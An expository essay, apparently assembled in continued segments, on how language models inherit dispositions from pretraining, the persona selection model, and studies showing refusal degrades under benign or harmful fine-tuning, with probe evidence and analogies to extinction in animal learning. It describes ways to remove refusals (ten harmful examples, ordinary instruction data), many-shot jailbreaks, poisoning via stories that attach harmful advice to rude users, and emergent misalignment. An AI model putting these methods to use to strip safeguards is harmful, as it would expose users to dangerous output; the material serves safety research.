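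Breeding is a better comparison than natural selection for the control people have over the result. But both change what the next generation is born with, whereas training repeatedly adjusts a single model. Pretraining is therefore closer to a long upbringing than to either when the question is how deeply a model holds a disposition.

### Pretraining as an inheritance for the assistant

Pretraining is learning. The model gets all of its knowledge of bank fraud, politeness and shutdown switches from text, so a strict ethologist would count none of it as innate. But the post-training that turns the model into an assistant has to start from what the model has already learned, much as a duckling has already heard its own calls when it hatches.

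The comparison is therefore useful if "inherited" means only "present before post-training". Even then, what counts as inherited is somewhat unclear, because some developers put chat-format material into midtraining.

Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, recommends evolutionary biology to her field. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), she adapts a remark by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky to say that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent. On this approach, a researcher who finds a structure in a finished model should ask when and how training produced it. Zing-Yang Kuo made much the same demand of psychologists who studied instinct.

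### What earlier models leave behind

Darwin thought that natural selection produced instincts, but that long-practised habits could sometimes become hereditary too. Weismann rejected the second idea, arguing that what an animal learns can't reach its germ cells. Language models have no comparable barrier, because an assistant's learned behaviour goes into its replies, which go into the training data of later models.

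*llms roleplay characters* points out that the training data for the earliest chatbots described plenty of fictional robots but none that behaved as the new assistant was supposed to. Today's models can draw on a great deal of training text about how language models behave.

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes two ways one model's behaviour could pass to another without anyone intending it. Developers train new models on answers and reasoning that older models wrote, usually choosing those that solved a problem correctly. The new model may pick up the older model's traits along with its solutions. Models also learn from what people write about AI in general, and perhaps about assistants such as Claude or ChatGPT.

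Some experimental evidence supports the first route. In one experiment that Forethought cites, a student model picked up a teacher model's intentions from its output even though the researchers had removed every case in which the teacher acted on them. In another, a student picked up a teacher's positive attitude towards some target even though other models had filtered the data to remove that attitude. Web text about AI seems to have a weaker effect, since post-training removes most of that effect.

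These results show that inheritance between models can happen, but not how much happens between commercial models. A new assistant may resemble its predecessor because the company wrote similar instructions for both, or because customers complain when behaviour changes. Forethought expects that developers can override narrow, easily noticed behaviours by training against them, but thinks more abstract attitudes could be harder to change. That seems reasonable, but nobody has tested it directly.

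A model may learn to refuse partly from transcripts of older models refusing. A closer biological parallel to this than Darwin's inherited habits is the song of the regent honeyeater, which died out in zoos when the young had no wild adults to copy. If refusal is partly learned this way, leaving those transcripts out of the training data should weaken the model's refusals.

### The persona selection model

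Pretraining text covers many kinds of people and machines, so it isn't obvious why one character should emerge from it. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who all work at Anthropic, set out an explanation that several earlier writers had developed.

To predict the text of a novel, a model has to track what the characters want and know. Marks and colleagues gave a base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues use "persona" for any character that a model can simulate, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems.

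The formal statement of *the persona selection model* has four steps. First, pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, including many guesses about what an "Assistant" in a conversation might be like. Second, post-training acts as evidence, because training on a reply makes personas that would have given that reply more probable and the others less so. Third, the result is still a distribution, so chance and the contents of a conversation affect which version of the Assistant appears. Fourth, one predicts what the system will do by asking what this Assistant would do. A base model's alignment prior is the spread of good and bad behaviour it draws on when asked to play an Assistant.

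Suppose developers train a model to refuse to write a fake bank message. A principled person would refuse, but so would a timid clerk who follows rules or a cynic who knows the boss is watching. Training on this example makes all three characters more probable and doesn't distinguish between them. They would act differently in situations the training never covered, so even a perfect record of refusals doesn't show which character is behind them.

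On this view, small choices of wording in the responses used for training also matter. Developers who want a model to keep its hidden instructions confidential can train it to say either that it doesn't know what they are or that it can't share them. Marks and colleagues predict that training it to say it doesn't know would favour a persona more willing to lie in general.

Some of the best evidence comes from models that generalise in ways that make sense for a person. After training on archaic names for birds, a model answered other questions as though it were the nineteenth century, and said there were 38 US states. Another model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told it was Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no examples of this. The theory also accounts for emergent misalignment, in which training a model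 on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

Assistants also describe themselves in oddly human ways. A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Rewards in post-training seem unlikely to have produced that description.

Researchers can look inside the network for patterns of activity that correspond to traits. Marks and colleagues describe one pattern that separates the Assistant from other characters. It already exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful human professionals. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes (simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal states) detect emotion as accurately in base models as in their post-trained versions. Both findings suggest that post-training reuses representations from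 pretraining. But a base model can represent anger without tending to act angrily, so finding a concept in a base model isn't evidence that the corresponding disposition also came from pretraining.

Refusal may be a partial exception to this reuse. Marks and colleagues cite work that found a small share of features, under 1% in one case, that exist only in post-trained models. Those features often relate to refusal and to how the model answers false statements. Marks and colleagues also warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to underestimate how much post-training adds.

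### How much the persona explains

Much of this evidence existed before Marks and colleagues wrote, and a flexible theory about characters could also have explained some of the opposite results. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the bird names, because archaic names are more common in nineteenth-century writing. Successful predictions of new results would be stronger evidence.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. On one extreme view, the model is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, that has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system running a simulation, and only the Assistant has goals. An intermediate possibility is a simple "router" that learns to switch between personas.

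A router that selects which persona a model plays could undermine honesty even if no persona is dishonest. In one example, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be sincere, but the system as a whole would be withholding information it has.

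Two observations show that the Assistant's traits can extend beyond its own lines in a conversation. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water. Claude wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants of this test, its base model usually gave each result a probability of about one half. When they gave Claude the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no chat formatting, it always changed the subject. A habit that depended on the chat format should have failed there, so at least this part of Claude's refusal doesn't depend on that format. The observations don't establish what it does depend on, because a shoggoth that shared the Assistant's preferences would act in the same way.

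*Story Imprinting* (2026) poses a more direct difficulty. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, including 100 in which a helpful character responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. In ordinary conversations afterwards, the Assistant gave harmful advice 16% of the time if the user turned rude and never if the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

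The stories had no AI characters, so they gave no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like. Some of the traits were also arbitrary. In one set of stories, helpful characters began talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The Assistant picked up the bee trait more often than the crow trait. No familiar type of person is both kind and prone to talking about bees, so it seems strained to say that training selected one. *Story Imprinting* instead proposes that a model carries a behaviour over from one situation to another when its internal states in the two are similar enough.

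Under this proposal, an assistant's behaviour still depends on characters who resemble it, which is the part of the persona theory that matters most here. But post-training is not limited to picking from a stock of coherent people. The inheritance is also less secure, since 100 stories were enough to attach a harmful reaction to a character who otherwise stayed helpful. The effect may be smaller in larger and more varied training mixtures, as it was when the experimenters diluted the stories for a base model.

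### A prior and a cue

The persona theory treats a disposition as a prior that evidence can overturn, while classical habit learning treats it as a response to a cue. A model with either kind of disposition could refuse 99% of harmful requests, so nobody could tell from the refusals alone which kind it had.

Let $R$ be the hypothesis that the Assistant is a character who refuses harmful requests, and $C$ the hypothesis that it is one who complies. Bayes' rule says how a sequence of training examples $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ should change the odds between them:

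$$\log\frac{P(R \mid x_1,\ldots,x_n)}{P(C \mid x_1,\ldots,x_n)} = \log\frac{P(R)}{P(C)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i \mid R)}{P(x_i \mid C)}$$

The left side is the log posterior odds, which equals the log prior odds plus the sum of the examples' log likelihood ratios. Each ratio measures how much better one hypothesis predicts an example than the other does. The terms add this way if the examples are independent once we know which character we have.

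Suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 in favour of $R$, and a character who complies is twice as likely to produce each new example. Each example then halves the odds in favour of $R$.

| Contrary examples | Odds of $R$ to $C$ | Probability of $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 3 | 12.4 to 1 | 93% |
| 6 | 1.5 to 1 | 61% |
| 7 | 0.77 to 1 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.10 to 1 | 9% |

Seven examples are enough to make $C$ the more likely hypothesis, because $2^7 = 128$ is more than 99. If each example were only 1.1 times as likely under $C$, it would take 49. If each were equally likely under both hypotheses, no number of examples would be enough. An insurer's claims letters should be almost equally likely under both, since an assistant that refuses to help with nerve agents and one that doesn't would write much the same letter about a burst pipe. So if refusal is a well-supported prior, training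 on claims letters should barely change it.

An association with a cue works differently. Let $c$ be 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{comply})} = b + wc$$

With $b = -4.6$ and $w = 9.2$, using natural logarithms, the odds of refusing are about 99 to 1 with the cue and 1 to 99 without it. Removing the cue nearly eliminates refusals, even without any contrary examples.

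In practice the two are harder to separate, because a conversation can also supply evidence about the Assistant. In a many-shot jailbreak, a user fills the prompt with made-up exchanges in which the Assistant helps with harmful requests, and the model continues the pattern. These examples can overcome a strong prior without any training. Rewording a prompt without adding evidence about the Assistant's character shouldn't overcome that prior, so it is a better test for a cue.

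Gradient training only approximates Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the examples makes no difference and a repeated example adds no information, but a network can forget what it learned earlier as it trains on later examples, and it changes further each time it sees the same example. The size of each adjustment also depends on a setting that developers choose. Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a character that started with a probability of zero, whereas post-training can teach a model a new format for using software tools. Marks and colleagues call the claim that fine-tuning is just this kind of updating somewhat too strong.

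Training also affects traits unevenly. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how personas change models' answers before and after training. Training could make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to one particular attribute. The calculation is useful for contrasting a disposition that gives way to contrary evidence with one that fails when its cue is missing, but because training is uneven, "seven examples" is not a forecast for a real model.

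### Four tests of depth

Researchers can measure how hard a disposition is to remove by how much further training it takes to reduce it to a chosen level. They can count examples or training steps, but the content of the examples matters as much as their number. A hundred replies that help with harmful requests are strong evidence against refusal, while a hundred claims letters are almost no evidence against it. It is therefore more worrying if refusal collapses after training on the letters than after training on the harmful replies.

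Ease of recovery is how little training it takes to bring the disposition back. The mice in the tone experiment resumed licking within a few trials, so extinction had not erased what they had learned. The equivalent test for a model compares it with a similar model that never had the disposition. If the first model relearns refusal from 20 examples and the second needs 2,000, something survived the removal. If both need 20, the first model's quick recovery shows only that refusal is easy to learn.

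To measure reach beyond the training setting, researchers teach a behaviour in one area and look for it in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one topic, such as medicine, and tested them on others. Across models and most training settings, the rates in the two areas followed one line:

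$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is how often the behaviour appears on the training topic, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is how often it appears on the new one. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about eleven times as much as one from 50% to 51%. The slope $\beta$ measures how strongly changes on the training topic carry over to the new one.

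Sycophancy carried over almost completely, with nearly the same rate on new topics as on the old one. Unsafe advice carried over less. When Mukherjee and colleagues used the line to predict a model they had left out, it typically explained 94% of the variation in sycophancy and 67% in unsafe advice. Training for longer or with a different step size mostly moved a model along the same line, but training only three of the model's layers could change the slope. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when they trained the earliest three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. How far a disposition carries over therefore depends on where in the network the learning happens as well as on what the model learns, so a fair comparison between dispositions has to use the same training method.

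Withholding training data is the nearest equivalent to a deprivation experiment. Researchers train one model with a certain kind of text and another without it, then give both the same post-training. They have more control than Gottlieb had over his ducklings, because they can search the whole dataset. But a filter for stories about robots will miss a novel about a loyal servant, and *Story Imprinting* gives reason to think such a novel could also affect the model's behavior. Replacing the text with its opposite can reveal more than removing it, as playing a chicken's call to the ducklings did. Tinbergen's rule for reporting still applies. If a model that has read nothing about AI shutdown accepts shutdown after the usual post-training, it didn't need that text, but it may have needed something else the researchers left in.

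## Does refusal survive further training?

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples could remove a well-trained model's refusals. More surprisingly, fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with nothing harmful in it also weakened refusal, so a customer could make an assistant less safe by accident.

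This result is awkward for the idea that refusal is a well-supported prior, since harmless examples are almost no evidence against it.

Qi and colleagues suggested two causes. The model might forget its safety training, or training only on helpful answers might upset a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. They didn't test whether forgetting was to blame, but Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) have since tested this on 138 fine-tuned models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*.

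### Which harmless data weaken refusal

Cao and colleagues started with eight open chat models from five families, with 8 billion to 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned each one on five harmless datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers, and Code-Alpaca contains programming instructions with answers. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. Each run used 1,600 examples and a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. They ran each combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the random seed, which produced 120 models. They made another 18 by retraining all the weights of two of the original models on the three instruction datasets.

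They then gave every model 288 harmful requests and had another language model label the replies. A second labeling model, from a different family, matched the first on whether a reply complied in 98.7% of cases for most of the LoRA models and 93.3% for the fully retrained ones. No human checked the labels, so the exact rates are less reliable than the differences between models.

The table shows harmful compliance as a percentage, with the range across runs.

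| Model | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After maths or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 | 0.3–1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 46.2–91.7 | 21.9–28.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 9.7–23.6 | 1.7–5.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 6.9–47.6 | 24.3–35.8 (maths), 0.3 (medical) |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 10.1–35.8 | 0.7–1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 0.3–1.0 |
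| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 11.1–21.9 | 0.3–2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 0.7 | 53.5–84.4 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights | 3.1 | 40.6–70.8 | not tested |

Before fine-tuning, for example, Llama declined to explain how to rob a bank. It began to set out a plan after fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, but still declined after fine-tuning on maths problems.

Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models. Excluding Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs, on Dolly in 18 and on Code-Alpaca in 15. Harmful compliance rose by a median of 22, 22 and 15 points, respectively.

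Training on the maths problems left refusal almost unchanged in seven models but badly damaged it in OLMo-2. Runs that differed only in their random seed typically ended about 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart. A developer who fine-tunes a model once and finds its refusals intact has therefore learned something about that copy, but little about what would happen if they trained on the same data again.

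The contrast between training on general instructions and training on narrow tasks looks more like the loss of a cue than the overturning of a prior. Many harmful test requests are phrased like Alpaca instructions ("explain how to", "provide a list of") and look nothing like maths problems, so training on instructions might change how the model begins its reply to anything phrased that way. This is a guess, and OLMo-2 is a counterexample. Cao and colleagues leave open why only some training data weaken refusal.

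### The refusal direction and the first few words

To check whether a model has forgotten how to refuse, researchers need to know where in the network to look. At each token, a model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the average state for harmful requests with the average for harmless ones, and found that the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one largely controls refusal. Suppressing that direction stops a model from refusing, while adding more of it makes the model refuse harmless requests too. Later work found several related directions rather than one.

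Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after each request to mark the start of the assistant's turn. In 2025, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that the model's internal state at the last token of the request tracks whether the request is harmful, while its state at the last formatting token, just before the reply, tracks refusal. Harmfulness and refusal usually occur together, which is why a single direction had seemed to represent both.

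Another 2025 paper by Qi and colleagues, *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of a reply. A reply that opens with "I can't" tends to continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "1." tends to continue as a list of steps. On this shallow-alignment account, any training that changes how replies begin could remove refusal, even if the model still internally represents the request as harmful.

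### What the frozen probes found

A lower refusal rate after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If it can't, a developer needs to teach it the distinction again; otherwise, the developer needs to repair something else.

Cao and colleagues used probes to separate the two cases. On each original model, they fitted one simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the internal state at the end of the request, and another using the state just before the reply. They then applied both classifiers, unchanged, to the fine-tuned copies. An unchanged probe works only if the information is still in much the same form. Fitting a new probe to each copy would have shown only that the information was somewhere in the network.

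A probe gives each request a score. The researchers measured how far apart the scores of the two kinds of request were, and how much of that separation remained after fine-tuning:

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{after}}}{d'_{\text{before}}}$$

Measured at the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models. It was no lower in the models that complied most, including a version of Ministral that helped with 91.7% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning had moved the internal states a long way, but in directions that left the separation intact.

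Just before the reply, median retention was 0.87 in the models that had kept their refusals and 0.38 in those whose refusals had weakened. The scores of harmless requests stayed the same, while those of harmful requests moved towards them by varying amounts. In the weakened models, the gap between the two averages shrank to 0.53 of its original size and the spread of the scores grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives about 0.41, close to the measured retention of 0.38. At the original cut-off, the frozen probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this position, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. It still almost always scored harmful requests above harmless ones, so the distinction was smaller but still present.

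Across all 138 models, the more compliance with harmful requests had risen, the less separation remained between harmful and harmless requests just before the reply, with a rank correlation of −0.87. Individual requests showed the same pattern. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the harmful requests that a model went on to help with had a median score of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. After Llama was trained further on Alpaca, for example, a request for tools that harvest email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01 and Llama complied, while a request about stealing personal information stayed near 1 and Llama refused it.

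The drift also came early. An eighth of the way through training, the models that eventually weakened had already lost half their separation, but their harmful compliance had risen by only 9 points, out of an eventual 22.

The table gives median retention under several versions of the test.

| Test | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal kept | Before reply, refusal weakened | Before reply, refusal kept |
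|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Probe fitted afresh to each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The last row is a control that uses a probe for length, which has nothing to do with harm. This probe also did worse just before the reply, so fine-tuning disturbs that position in general. The harmfulness probe lost less than the length probe where refusal survived and more where refusal weakened. The second row shows that a new probe could recover part of the loss, so fine-tuning had rearranged some of the information about harmfulness without removing it.

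The third row is the most important qualification. The harmful and harmless requests in the main test came from different datasets, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from other sources, the probes were weaker even in the original models, and retention at the end of the request fell to 0.84 in the weakened models. So fine-tuning damaged the distinction somewhat at the end of the request, but much less than it did just before the reply.

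Probes can also detect information that a network doesn't use, so harmfulness could remain readable at the end of the request without contributing to refusal. Other researchers have found it readable in base models, before any safety training. Fine-tuning may therefore preserve knowledge from pretraining about which requests are harmful and weaken what safety training added.

The experiments covered supervised fine-tuning on English data, in open models of up to 32 billion weights. Leading commercial assistants may behave differently, particularly those that reason at length before they answer. Cao and colleagues tested one small reasoning model, but it almost stopped reasoning after fine-tuning on instructions, so they couldn't fairly compare its refusals before and after.

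### A broken route from recognition to refusal

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reached a similar conclusion by studying how the network produces its reply. They argue that pretraining gives a model its representations of harmful content, that safety training adds a route from those representations to a refusal, and that fine-tuning on harmless data breaks this route.

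Retraining all the weights of the standard Llama 3.1 8B model on just 100 harmless examples raised its compliance with harmful requests from 6% to 75%. Versions of Llama and Qwen2.5 7B with extra safety training complied with none of the harmful requests before the same retraining. Afterward, Llama complied 86% of the time if its extra safety training had used 256 examples, and 60% if it had used about 10,000. For Qwen the figures were 72% and 68%. Roughly forty times as much safety training of the same kind gave only limited protection.

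Some researchers had attributed the loss of refusal to a minority of harmless examples whose training signal opposes the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training a model on the 100 examples that conflicted least, and it still complied with more than half of harmful requests. Conflict made the loss of refusal worse but wasn't necessary for it.

They translated the network's internal state at each layer into the words it made most likely. In the damaged model, refusal words still gained strength in the later layers, but words that begin a helpful answer gained more, so they outranked the refusal words that used to come out ahead. This fits the drift that Cao and colleagues measured just before the reply.

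Guo and colleagues have weaker evidence for where in the network the damage occurs. When they copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one, refusal words regained 96.9% of their lead over compliance words. But they calculated that lead from the final layer's state, so copying the state should restore most of the lead wherever the damage began. They also found that refusal had become 11 times more sensitive to small changes in the last layer's weights, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. Some increase is expected once refusals are rare, because the training signal for an unlikely reply tends to be larger. In Cao and colleagues' models, the states of the weakened and unweakened copies began to diverge between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, so the damage is probably not limited to the last layer.

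Training this intense also damaged abilities other than refusal. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the standard Llama model fell from 69% to 55% after the 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left Llama's harmful compliance at 2%, although 5,000 raised it to 45%. Differences in how intensely researchers trained their models probably explain much of the disagreement between studies about how fragile refusal is.

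Harmful training data may do a different kind of damage. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples. The model's states moved away from the directions associated with refusal, and the directions themselves also moved. Refusal lost this way may not be as recoverable as refusal lost through training on harmless data.

### Stock phrases and needless refusals

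Safety-trained models often refuse in the same few words. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected replies to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions. Half of Llama 3 8B's replies to the harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information", while no single opening accounted for much more than 1% of its replies to the harmless ones.

Researchers suspected that a model learns a fixed refusal phrase with little connection to the meaning of the request. To test this, they trained copies of a model to answer harmful requests in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, with a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or with a safe reply written for that request. The model learned the fixed refusal and the unrelated sentence in much the same way, reproducing each almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, even for harmful requests it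 hadn't seen.

They then compared how well two kinds of refusal lasted. They gave three base models safety training with either stock refusals or natural replies that explained what was wrong with the request, then trained the models on 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the share of replies to harmful requests that a language model judged harmful.

| Base model | Stock refusals, before and after | Natural replies, before and after |
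|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49%, then 75% | 29%, then 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 24%, then 87% | 11%, then 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42%, then 80% | 35%, then 61% |

Natural replies made all three models safer than stock refusals did at both stages, but it is less clear whether their effect lasted better. The share of harmful replies rose less with natural replies for Llama (26 points against 38) and slightly less for Mistral, but it rose more for Qwen (30 points against 26). Qwen's stock refusals had worked poorly from the beginning, so there was less safety to lose. Even with natural replies, much of the safety was lost, and more than half of every model's final replies were harmful. Better wording helps, but it is far from enough to make refusal durable.

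Developers also have good reason to train out needless refusals of innocent requests that sound dangerous. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that this can also weaken refusal of harmful requests, though only under certain conditions. Cao and colleagues' probes suggest why. In the original models, the probe just before the reply flagged nearly all harmful requests from new sources, but also 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful. The probe at the end of the request flagged only 1% to 6% of those harmless requests. Justified and needless refusals therefore look alike just before the reply, and training against one could easily weaken the other. A developer who reduces needless refusals should retest whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

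### Lost responses in animals

A conditioned response that fades in extinction, as the mice's licking did, can come back without any retraining. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, this is why researchers now widely reject the assumption of several classical theories of conditioning that the animal has unlearned the connection.

An extinguished response can return with time alone. This is called spontaneous recovery, and Pavlov had noticed it by 1927. The response can also return with a change of place, which is called renewal. To test for renewal, experimenters train an animal in one setting, extinguish the response in another, and then put the animal back in the first. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* reports that renewal occurs in humans, rodents and pigeons. Therapists treat phobias by extinction, so somebody who has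 learned to be calm around spiders in a clinic may be frightened again elsewhere.

In reinstatement, the original outcome alone brings the response back. Suppose a rat has learned to fear a tone that came before a shock, then lost that fear. A few shocks without the tone will make it fear the tone again. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* notes that this works better if the shocks come in the place where experimenters later test the rat.

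In *Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction*, Mark Bouton argues that extinction leaves the original learning in place and adds new learning that depends heavily on context. For example, an animal that has learned that a tone means food keeps that learning during extinction, but also learns that the tone doesn't mean food at that place and time. The context appears to determine which of the two applies, according to Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues' *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*.

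A fourth sign that learning has survived is that the animal relearns the response faster than it first learned it. Psychologists call the time or effort saved "savings". A test for savings doesn't always succeed, so it is informative when it does. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) describes experiments in which researchers strengthened a connection between nerve cells, reversed the change, and then strengthened the connection again. The second strengthening took as long as the first.

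### Does refusal show savings?

Refusal comes back quickly after further training weakens it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three harmless datasets, which raised its harmful compliance from 1.5% to between 7.6% and 30.9%. They then trained it on ten copies of a single example, in which a question about bypassing security checks receives a polite refusal. Harmful compliance fell to zero. The same example also worked on models deliberately trained on harmful material. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so they used ten for GPT-4.1, and its harmful compliance fell from 12.4% back to zero.

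Guo and colleagues found much the same. Ten safety examples undid the effect of 100 harmless ones, and 50 undid the effect of 5,000.

These results look like savings, but a savings test needs the comparison with a model that never had the disposition:

$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{relearn}}}{n_{\text{first}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{relearn}}$ is the number of examples needed to restore refusal to a given level, and $n_{\text{first}}$ is the number needed to reach that level in a similar model that never learned to refuse. Neither group's main results include this second kind of model.

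$n_{\text{first}}$ might be small, for two reasons. In Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues' experiment, a model learned a stock refusal within about 100 steps and applied it to requests it had never seen. *Safety at One Shot* also offers an explanation for the quick repair that doesn't require any surviving memory of refusal. The training signal from one general refusal points in nearly the same direction as the signal from a whole batch, so training on one teaches the model most of what training on many would.

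The repaired models' scores also suggest that the example taught something new. Mistral started at 23.6%, rose to as much as 45.2% after harmless training, and fell to between 16.4% and 18.5% after the repair, which made it safer than it was at the start. Qwen2.5 also ended below its starting level. If the example had only uncovered the original disposition, we would expect the scores to return to their original levels. The extra improvement could come from a stronger general tendency to refuse. The team's listed tests of usefulness, such as maths, database queries and general knowledge, wouldn't show whether needless refusals increased.

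Researchers have run better tests for other kinds of learning. *Lost but not erased* (2026) represents an adopted child with a speech model that learns one language and then loses it while learning another. The researchers retrained such models on the first language and counted the steps they needed to reach a set accuracy. The adoptee models had an advantage, and the researchers tried to locate it by swapping layers with models that had learned only the later language. The same design would work for refusal. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) lists other comparisons researchers have used, including one with the learner's own earlier progress. A developer with records of the original safety training could easily make that comparison, although a finished model may learn anything faster than an unfinished one.

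*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports that after 150 steps of training on a new task, a model's accuracy on an old set of facts fell to about 10%. After retraining on half of those facts, it scored nearly 100% on the other half. The facts were about fictional people, and knowing one person's birthplace doesn't reveal another's, so the model must have retained the facts it wasn't retrained on. The same test would be less conclusive for refusal. A model that learns to refuse bomb-making questions may also refuse questions about poison because the lesson generalises, even if it had never learned to refuse them before.

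A different result from Guo and colleagues is better evidence that some safety training survives, because it involved no retraining. They made the damaged Llama models begin every reply with an apology such as "I'm sorry". In the version with 256 extra safety examples, harmful compliance fell from 86% to 35%. In the version with about 10,000, it fell from 60% to 2%. The fall alone proves little, because even a base model might continue an apology with a refusal. But the same apology removed about three-fifths of the harmful replies in the first version and nearly all in the second. The most likely explanation is that more of the larger safety training had survived.

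This resembles renewal, in that a familiar starting point brings back a response that had seemed lost. It also fits the shallow-alignment account, since fine-tuning seems to have damaged the model's ability to begin a refusal more than its ability to continue one. But it isn't quite renewal, because the apology is already part of the response. Researchers could test for renewal more closely by safety-training a model in one chat format, doing the harmless fine-tuning in another, and then checking whether refusal returns in the first.

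### Where the comparison with extinction fails

Spontaneous recovery has no direct equivalent in AI models, because a model doesn't change when nobody is training it. The closest parallel is recovery during further training. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a model two sets of invented biographical facts, then trained it only on new facts whose answers overlapped with one of the sets. Its recall of the other set collapsed, partly returned as training continued, and then slowly eroded. The researchers never showed it those facts again, so the knowledge that returned must have survived the collapse.

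Palit and colleagues propose that the new training first shifts all the old internal states in the same direction, towards the new answers. The old facts become unreadable but keep their positions relative to one another. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shared shift interferes, and a standard step that rescales the states causes training to reverse it. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts accumulate and last. When the researchers subtracted the shared shift, the collapse disappeared.

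Refusal doesn't seem to follow this course. In Cao and colleagues' models, median harmful compliance rose at every checkpoint and never turned back. In Guo and colleagues' Llama models, it was slightly lower after 5,000 examples than after 100 in two versions and higher in the third, but by then the models had lost so much general ability that a small fall means little. The internal changes differ too. Just before the reply, harmful requests drifted by different amounts and harmless ones stayed still, so subtracting one common shift wouldn't put everything back. (Whether the model is also returning to its pretraining behaviour, the proposed effect called elasticity, is a separate question.)

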